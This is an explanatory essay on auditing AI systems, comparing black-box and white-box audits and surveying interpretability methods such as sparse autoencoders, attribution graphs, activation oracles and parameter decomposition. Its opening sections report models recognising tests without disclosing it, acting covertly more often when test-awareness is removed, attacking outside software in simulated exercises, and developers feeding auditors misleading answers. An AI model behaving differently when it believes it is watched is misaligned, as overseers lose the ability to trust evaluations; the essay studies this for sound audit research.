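### When a test differs from real use

The calculations so far assume that the system treats a test case exactly as it would a real one. A lender could deliberately violate that assumption. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. With only the query and the yes-or-no answer, their detector did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), however many queries it had. It did better when it also had some of the network's internal values. An outside auditor of a lender can instead use decisions that applicants have already received, which the lender cannot falsify without contradicting the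 letters it sent.

A further difficulty is that language models can often recognise a test without any help from the developer, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which kind each one was. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. An AUROC of 0.89 means that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 89 per cent of the time. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

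These scores have some weaknesses. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variance in the ratings. And the benchmark puts the question to models directly, so it measures whether they can recognise a test, not whether they would consider the possibility unprompted.

Models sometimes mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, and told the testers "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." At one reasoning setting, Apollo found such remarks in the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. At the highest setting, the figure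 for Astra was 50.6 per cent.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested can badly underestimate how often it recognises a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy institute, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined activations instead, and in all six models it studied, a simple probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

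Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers deleted its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. The effect was incomplete in both cases, and the speaker says the researchers do not fully know why. Other factors may also have influenced the model, or deleting the visible reasoning may have left some awareness in place.

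A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use, if the model attacks only because it believes nobody will be harmed. The AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside software projects in some simulated security exercises, and that its reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated. The institute could not tell how much this influenced the attacks.

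Some evaluators have decided that a model's awareness of being tested limits what they can conclude. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra was aware of the tests and Apollo had three days to run them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites another case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because of evaluation awareness.

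A developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, researchers had Astra produce a new final turn for real conversations that were otherwise unchanged, while another model simulated the responses of software tools. A judge that saw the original and the replay side by side picked the replay as real 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models.

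This affects claims about how a language model behaves when it detects no monitoring, which developers' safety reports increasingly have to support. The three-neuron loan network is unaffected because it receives the same two numbers whether the applicant is real or invented.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five limitations of black-box audits, and Cathy O'Neil answers each in a post on mathbabe. She agrees that several are real but denies that they are defects in an audit.

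The central disagreement is over whether an audit needs to examine a system's components. Casper and colleagues object that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying components separately, such as the filters on the system's inputs and outputs. O'Neil agrees, but replies that an audit is supposed to determine whether something is going wrong, not where, so an auditor who has shown that an algorithm treats Black patients badly has finished the job.

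This reply holds for claims about outcomes but not for claims about a component. Bommasani and colleagues could show which positions put Asian applicants at a disadvantage without identifying the part of the algorithm responsible. But if the lender promises that a filter removes every reference to religion before an application reaches the model, someone has to test the filter. Good decisions from the whole system would not prove that the filter works, since the model might have ignored religion anyway.

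Casper and colleagues also argue that outside testing cannot produce a general understanding of a system, because there are too many possible inputs and auditors must guess which ones matter. O'Neil responds that commercial auditors don't guess, but use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated actual people. This is a strong answer for claims about past treatment, where historical data is better evidence than any set of invented cases. Using historical data also avoids the problem of models recognising tests.

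But historical data cannot cover a system that nobody has used yet, or inputs that have not arrived. Records of a year in which every applicant had low debts would not reveal what neuron B or neuron C does. Using historical data also requires access to the records, which goes beyond black-box access. O'Neil's audits combine black-box testing with some of the data access that Casper and colleagues recommend, so the two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their articles suggest.

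Incomplete records can lead auditors to wrong conclusions as well as widen the intervals around their estimates. *Access Denied* (2025) examines how limits on data affect fairness audits, using cases such as a model of public health coverage in New York. It distinguishes three errors: an auditor may report a disparity that does not exist, miss one that does, or identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues found that, for measuring a fairness gap, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model.

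A third objection is that black-box results can mislead, because a system with biased reasoning may still pass statistical tests for discrimination. O'Neil says that an auditor has no reason to care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. This is convincing for a lender whose real decisions an auditor can keep checking. Biased reasoning harms applicants only if it affects decisions, and later checks can show if it starts to.

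Testing from the outside is much less convincing as support for a claim that a language model will behave well in situations that have not come up. The model's reasoning matters there because it affects what the model will do next, and the model may have passed its tests consistently only because it, or its developer, recognised them. Apollo, some of whose researchers helped to write the paper, argues that good behaviour is more reassuring when an auditor also knows that the reasons behind it are sound. Whether anyone can yet establish those reasons by looking inside the model is a separate question, and O'Neil doubts that even the people who write algorithms understand them.

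Both sides agree that explanations of a model's decisions are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues say that black-box methods often explain decisions poorly because they rely only on changing inputs and observing outputs, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions. O'Neil replies that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and that auditors should test for harm instead. But a test showing that a lender treats women fairly on average does not tell one woman why it rejected her application. Casper and colleagues note that European law may entitle her to an explanation, so declining to provide one does not solve the problem.

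The last objection is that outside tests give little help with repairs. O'Neil answers that repairs are an engineer's job, and that an auditor who also sold them would have a motive to find faults, or to find only the ones that could be fixed. This is a good reason to keep the two jobs apart, and financial auditing has similar rules on conflicts of interest. But somebody still has to check that a repair has worked. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who train a model on the examples it failed may leave the underlying problem untouched. An outside auditor can guard against this by testing the repaired model on cases the developer has not seen.

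That is enough for a loan model that won't be changed, but not when other people will be able to retrain the model and its developer claims to have permanently removed a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An auditor testing such a claim has to try retraining the model, which requires more access than sending it questions.

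## Dividing a network's activations into features

To learn anything about a language model's reasons, an auditor with white-box access has to divide the numbers inside it into parts and find out what each part does. The network is already built from neurons, attention heads and layers, so these are natural candidates.

### Why the built-in parts are poor units

Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers twice. First, the layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a block of neurons, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's list separately.

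Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to unrelated concepts and affect the model's behaviour on each. Suppose one neuron in the lender's language model is active for both overdue payments and football results. An order to switch it off because of its effect on one would also change how the model handles the other. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons, so switching off one of them may leave the concept almost intact.

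Some attention heads have a recognisable job. For example, if a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head attends to the token after the first B and raises the score for C. But Barez and colleagues report that later studies found these heads working within larger groups of features spread across layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that whole heads and MLP blocks play interesting roles in particular behaviours but do many unrelated jobs across the full range of text. A layer is an even coarser unit because it contains many heads and neurons.

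### Three concepts in two numbers

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose the lender's model has only two numbers for recording whether an application mentions a bankruptcy, a guarantor or self-employment. It can give each concept a direction, which here is a pair of values that it adds to the two numbers when the concept is present:

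- Bankruptcy: (1, 0)
- Guarantor: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Self-employment: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying each stored number by the matching value in that concept's pair and adding the results. It sets a negative total to zero.

| The application mentions | Stored numbers | Bankruptcy reading | Guarantor reading | Self-employment reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
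| Guarantor | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bankruptcy and guarantor | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when an application mentions only one concept. If it mentions two, their readings fall to half strength, and if it mentions all three, the readings are the same as if it mentioned none. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. Real models store thousands of numbers for each token, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another and so interfere much less.

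An auditor who studied only the first stored number would find that it responds to all three concepts. To find each concept separately, the auditor has to look for directions instead of single numbers.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every concept, and there is substantial evidence that some concepts do not correspond to a single direction.

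### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The auditor doesn't know the directions in advance, or even which concepts the model uses. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that searches for both. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the activations at one place in the network, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few features:

- Encoder: z = W₁h + b, with negative values set to zero
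- Decoder: ĥ = W₂z
- Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the sum of the values in z)

h is the original activation, z is a longer list of how active each feature is, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The columns of W₂ are the features' directions. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimize the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty for using features.

Suppose training has found the three directions in the loan example, b is zero and λ is 0.1. For an application that mentions only a bankruptcy, h is (1, 0). The encoder gives feature activations of 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. The loss is 0.1. Feature activations of 2, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (1, 0) exactly, but the loss would be 0.4. Without the penalty, both sets of activations would have the same loss, so training would not favor the first, which is the one a person can read.

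The penalty also shrinks the recorded strength of features. Recording the bankruptcy at 0.95 instead of 1 adds only 0.0025 to the squared error and cuts the penalty by 0.005, so the loss falls slightly. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. The Top-k autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

The features are numbered directions without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. The label is a guess based on selected examples, but researchers can test it by suppressing the feature and checking whether the concept, and little else, disappears from the model's answers.

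Sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from large models, and many of these features correspond much more closely to a single concept than individual neurons do.

### From features to a graph of one answer

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not the calculation that produced them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own activation threshold. Tracing a feature back to earlier ones therefore produces either an unmanageably large circuit or one that mixes up the network's behavior on a single input with its behavior in general.

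A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

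Swapping every MLP block for its transcoder features, and leaving the attention heads as they were, gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, an auditor using this replacement would be studying a model whose output differed from the original's on half of those prompts.

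To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for that prompt. If a block's true output at some position is 10 and the features account for 8, they add an error term of 2. They also copy the original network's scaling factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected replacement then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

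With these values held fixed, one feature's influence on another is a simple product, and the products can be drawn as an attribution graph. In the three-neuron loan network, neuron A contributes 4 × 1 = 4 to the output for the first applicant, and neuron B contributes 1 × −3 = −3. The graph would have two arrows into the output, marked 4 and −3, which add up to the score of 1.

Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Their graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour its first letter, and from there to a feature that favours "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing which words the attention heads attend to, which their method doesn't explain.

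A graph of the lender's decision could show that information about an overdraft reached the final answer, but not why the model attended to the overdraft and passed over a guarantor's letter. A rejected applicant might care a great deal about that reason. The error terms leave another gap, because they have no incoming arrows and so any influence that passes through them is unexplained.

The graphs are also large. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes, including features, by a factor of ten, losing a fifth of the behaviour explained, but a trimmed graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's work, reports that only about 25 per cent of prompts gave a satisfying insight, and that the graphs become harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. That success rate is good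 enough for researchers, who can choose their prompts, but an auditor who has to explain a contested refusal can't choose a different case.

### What counts against features as units

A governable unit needs a location and a stable, known function. Features have a location, but only relative to one trained autoencoder. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common and clear-cut features tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. A regulator that ordered a lender to suppress "feature 48,112" would also have to specify the autoencoder that defines it. Two auditors with equally good autoencoders could list different features for the same model.

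A larger autoencoder can split one feature into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks. That split is an improvement, but in other cases the new features merely detect particular words. No size is clearly the right one, so the number of concepts found in a model depends partly on the researcher's settings.

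Absorption is a more serious problem for anyone using a feature as an alarm. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Training favors this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. In the same way, a feature labelled "religion" in the lender's model could be active for most references to religion but stay at zero for "mosque". An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the model had ignored the applicant's religion. Comparing the feature with a probe trained on labelled examples can reveal such gaps, but an auditor who has that probe could use it in place of the feature.

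In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of features are dead, meaning that they are almost never active and therefore useless.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then announced in a LessWrong post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, that it was making them a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives the reasons. The team had expected a classifier built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. Results were similarly poor for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The team also sees no sign that the reconstruction error will go away, and it doubts that anyone knows how small it would have to be.

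Its main example comes from a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests because the model had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers compared activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method, despite years of work on them.

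Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or a record of which people and places a model has learned facts about. For a concept chosen in advance, it recommends building and studying a set of examples. This is sensible advice for auditors too. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a loan model represents applicants' sex can train a probe on labelled applications.

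### Turning activations into words

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new kind of sparse autoencoder for conversations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, improve the Jacobian lens, a different tool that uses one linear calculation per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its work. Their version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

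But much of the recent effort has gone into methods that don't produce a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that someone has to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. The newer methods train a language model to do this.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by training a copy of the model on about a million more examples. In some, the copy answers questions about instructions the original model had received. In others, it uses only the activations to classify a text or predict the words before or after a passage.

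To use the oracle, an auditor runs the original model on a text and takes activations from a middle layer. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder characters and a question, such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder, the auditor scales one of the original model's activations to match the size of the oracle's own activation, then adds it to that activation. Training the oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on one chip, while Barez and colleagues estimate that a full set of cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-weight model requires about 3,844 chip-hours. In tests with models trained to hide a secret word, the oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

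A correct answer from an oracle doesn't prove that the oracle has found anything about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Wrong and empty answers are also common. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts.

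The wording of a question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks the applicant is foreign may produce a plausible reply without using the activations. Natural-language autoencoders avoid this problem because they describe activations without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer's reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction.

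They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

- 1 − (squared reconstruction error ÷ squared error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

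Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and checked them for references to being evaluated. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions contained such references for more than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The method flagged two of 50 real coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The researchers use these rates to compare tests, not to estimate the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

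The descriptions contain many false statements, though anyone can check the ones about the input text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication on a smaller model, cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64 per cent of claims about the text's theme were accurate, but only 28 per cent of claims about names and 24 per cent about details. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, and there is no obvious reason to trust them more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

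The replication also tested whether good reconstruction indicates that the descriptions are true. Before the main training, both copies learn from descriptions written by Claude. The experimenters trained one autoencoder on ordinary descriptions and another on descriptions they had asked Claude to make false. The two ended with almost the same reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of the second autoencoder's statements did not fit the text. Even in the first, the share of accurate statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main training.

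One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of the description about that token scored 0.67. The experiment used a small, fairly old model and little data, and its ordinary autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's. It still shows that an auditor can't use the reconstruction score to confirm that a description is true.

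Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to help another model predict how editing a prompt would change the answer.

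Methods that describe activations in words are most useful for suggesting what an auditor should investigate. They don't divide the network into parts, so a regulator would have no component to attach a rule to. They also describe what an activation contains at one point without showing how the network calculated it. The weights determine that calculation, and some researchers now try to divide the weights directly.

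## Dividing the weights, and building networks in separable parts

To change a network, a developer has to change its weights, but finding a feature for bankruptcy in the lender's language model doesn't show which of the model's billions of weights produce that feature or use it later. A transcoder comes closer because it imitates the calculation, but it can reach the right answer through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour.

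Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose dividing the weights themselves. In their example, a network has learned that the sky is blue. Many neurons in several layers may contribute to this knowledge, but they argue that one particular set of changes to the weights would remove it without affecting how the network handles texts that don't involve the fact.

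### Two ways to divide the same weights

The first layer of the three-neuron loan network has four weights, which form a grid, or matrix:

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | −1 |
| Neuron B | −1 | 2 |

A rank-one piece of a matrix combines the inputs into a single number and then adds fixed multiples of that number to the neurons. There are many ways to write this matrix as a sum of two such pieces, including these:

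- **By neuron:** One piece computes (2 × income) − debt and adds it to neuron A. The other computes (2 × debt) − income and adds it to neuron B.
- **By sum and difference:** One piece computes income + debt and adds half of it to both neurons. The other computes income − debt, adds 1.5 times the result to neuron A and subtracts 1.5 times the result from neuron B.

For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, both divisions give neuron A a value of 4 and neuron B a value of 1. The values match for every other applicant too, because the parts of each division add up to the original weights.

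The two divisions differ in what happens when someone removes a piece. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 gets an output of 5. In the division by neuron, the second piece gives neuron B a value of −1, which the neuron turns into zero, so removing that piece doesn't change the output. In the division by sum and difference, removing the first piece lowers the output to 3, and removing the second lowers it to −4. The division by neuron therefore explains this approval with one piece instead of two. Parameter decomposition looks for divisions like this, in which most pieces are unnecessary for most inputs.

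In a large network, the best pieces don't have to correspond to individual neurons. There can also be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts that share the same neurons.

### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It found the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but it stored each piece as a full set of weights, so a hundred pieces took up as much memory as a hundred networks. It used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered for an input, a method that is often inaccurate. The user also had to guess in advance how many pieces an input would need.

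In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey switched to rank-one pieces of single matrices, which need far less memory. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test. A small extra network predicts how necessary each piece is for a given input, and training then weakens the unnecessary pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. They too tested only toy networks.

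Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a small language model. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, makes four demands:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights. An extra piece for each matrix holds any remainder, and training keeps it small.
2. As few pieces as possible are necessary for any one input.
3. Anyone can remove the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
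4. Each piece is simple. It has rank one, and training charges slightly more for a piece that is necessary half of the time than for two pieces that are each necessary a quarter of the time. This encourages training to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs.

In symbols, the core of the method is:

- Weights: W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder
- Strength of piece c on one input: m, anywhere between g and 1
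- Loss: (change in the output when the pieces run at strengths m) + λ × (sum of gᵖ over all pieces) + penalties for the remainder and for frequently necessary pieces

For each piece, v determines what it measures and u determines what it adds to the result. The predicted necessity, g, ranges from 0 (the piece may run at any strength, including zero) to 1 (it has to run at full strength). The exponent p falls during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the necessary pieces.

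The third demand rules out divisions that reproduce the outputs without describing the network. For example, someone could invent a separate piece for each past applicant, design it to give that applicant's decision, and declare all the other pieces unnecessary for that applicant. This lookup table would reproduce every past decision, and it would pass a test that always removed all the unnecessary pieces together. But if the test left some of them in, they would interfere and change the answer.

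Nobody can test every combination, because even 20 unnecessary pieces can be switched on and off in more than a million ways. Suppose ten of them each raise a score by 1 and the other ten each lower it by 1. Deciding by coin toss whether to remove each piece would typically change the score by about 2, but removing only the ten that lower it would raise it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most harmful combination by repeatedly adjusting the strengths in the direction that does more damage. They train the pieces to withstand these removals as well as random ones.

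They don't aim for perfect resistance, because superposition produces a lot of small interference even in a good division, and a search that can tailor its removals to a single text will add it up. When they evaluate the result, they make the search use the same removals for a whole batch of texts.

### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues divided 24 of its matrices into pieces. They left out the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back, which hold more than half of the weights. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which training used 9,972. On average, 205 pieces were necessary for each token.

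To measure how much of the model the pieces capture, they ran it with different sets of pieces and compared its prediction error with the original's at earlier stages of training:

| What runs | Prediction error | Share of the original's training that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces in full, the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
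| Necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row matters most to an auditor who wants a short explanation. A model made of only the pieces marked as necessary predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training, so an explanation limited to those pieces leaves out much of what the original learned.

The third demand is also met only when the search for harmful removals is fairly weak. After 20 steps of searching, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means identical, and after 160 steps they differed by 25. Removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore completely changes the output.

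How the weight pieces compare with transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. When each method used its standard training, the weight pieces reproduced the model's MLP blocks more accurately for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders to match the model's final output, as they had trained the weight pieces. One set of transcoders then raised the prediction error by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the weight pieces. But these transcoders were trained on clean inputs from the original model. When each one instead received inputs containing errors from earlier transcoders, transcoders trained this way raised the prediction error by 2.9 to 3.5. The weight pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement, which suggests that they depend less on their training conditions.

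The number of pieces also depends less on the researcher's settings than the number of features does. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count used a different method from the one that gave 9,972. But the pieces vary between runs. The average similarity between a piece and its closest match in a run with a different random start was 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good divisions. If so, a piece, like a feature, is defined only for one run of the method.

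An advantage of the method is that it can divide attention into pieces, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder graphs leave attention unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces that make the model attend to recent tokens. Both span several attention heads, and removing their joint contribution eliminated this behaviour in all the heads that had clearly shown it. An auditor who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism.

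### Editing one piece by hand

Because the pieces consist of the model's own weights, changing one edits the model. Bushnaq and colleagues found several pieces in the third layer that are active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but mostly inactive when the same character appears elsewhere. They kept what one of these pieces measures but changed what it adds, so that it raises the score for the letter "o". The edited model became much more likely to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

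Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with ordinary fine-tuning, in which training adds a small adjustment to the same matrix. Fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but the model's predictions on other text more. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. They say they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted only to emoticons.

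The edit shows that a developer can locate a weight piece and change it with a roughly predictable effect, at least in a favourable case. The hand edit is also easier to inspect than fine-tuning, because a reviewer can see which piece changed and what it now adds. But the edit involved emoticons, which don't concern regulators. A behaviour that would concern them, such as a tendency to turn down women, might involve hundreds of pieces that also have legitimate uses.

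### Larger models

Llama 4 Maverick, the model in Anthropic's FlashProve tests, has about 6,000 times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided. The only outside test on larger models had discouraging results. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the adversarial method to one matrix from each of three models. A language model was shown four texts that activated one piece and one text that activated a different piece, and was asked to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The language model succeeded 37 per cent of the time for GPT-2 small, but only 20 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent for Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Edits that removed selected pieces were no better targeted than edits that removed random ones.

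This may be somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, since Bushnaq and colleagues divided all the layers of a model together and advise readjusting the settings for each new model. Cao and colleagues also have an interest in promoting their own rival method. It ties each weight piece to an activation feature, so the piece runs only when the feature is present, and trains the pieces to match the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final output. With this method, the success rate in the odd-one-out test was 57 to 68 per cent.

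In Qwen-3-8B, edits based on this method were 6.7 times as well targeted as random edits. But they still changed the intended feature only about a twentieth as much as they changed other features. That is too imprecise for a regulator to order a change to one piece and expect the rest of the model to stay the same.

### Training networks to have fewer connections

Developers can also design a network to be easier to divide. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread a concept over many neurons.

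For each of 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its neurons detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

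Another circuit closes lists inside other lists. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and confirmed that the model then closes one bracket where it should close two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Auditors would want more results like this, in which someone finds a fault by studying the mechanism and then confirms it with an ordinary test.

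Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect to build a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the developers describes having to train a new model as a downside they accept because it makes the circuits so clean. They have also tried training a sparse model to mirror an existing ordinary one. In preliminary results, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse copy and translating that change back made the ordinary model much more likely to close a quotation with the wrong mark.

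Even in these expensive models, many parts don't have a single known function. The four components in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. A change to one component could therefore affect other tasks.

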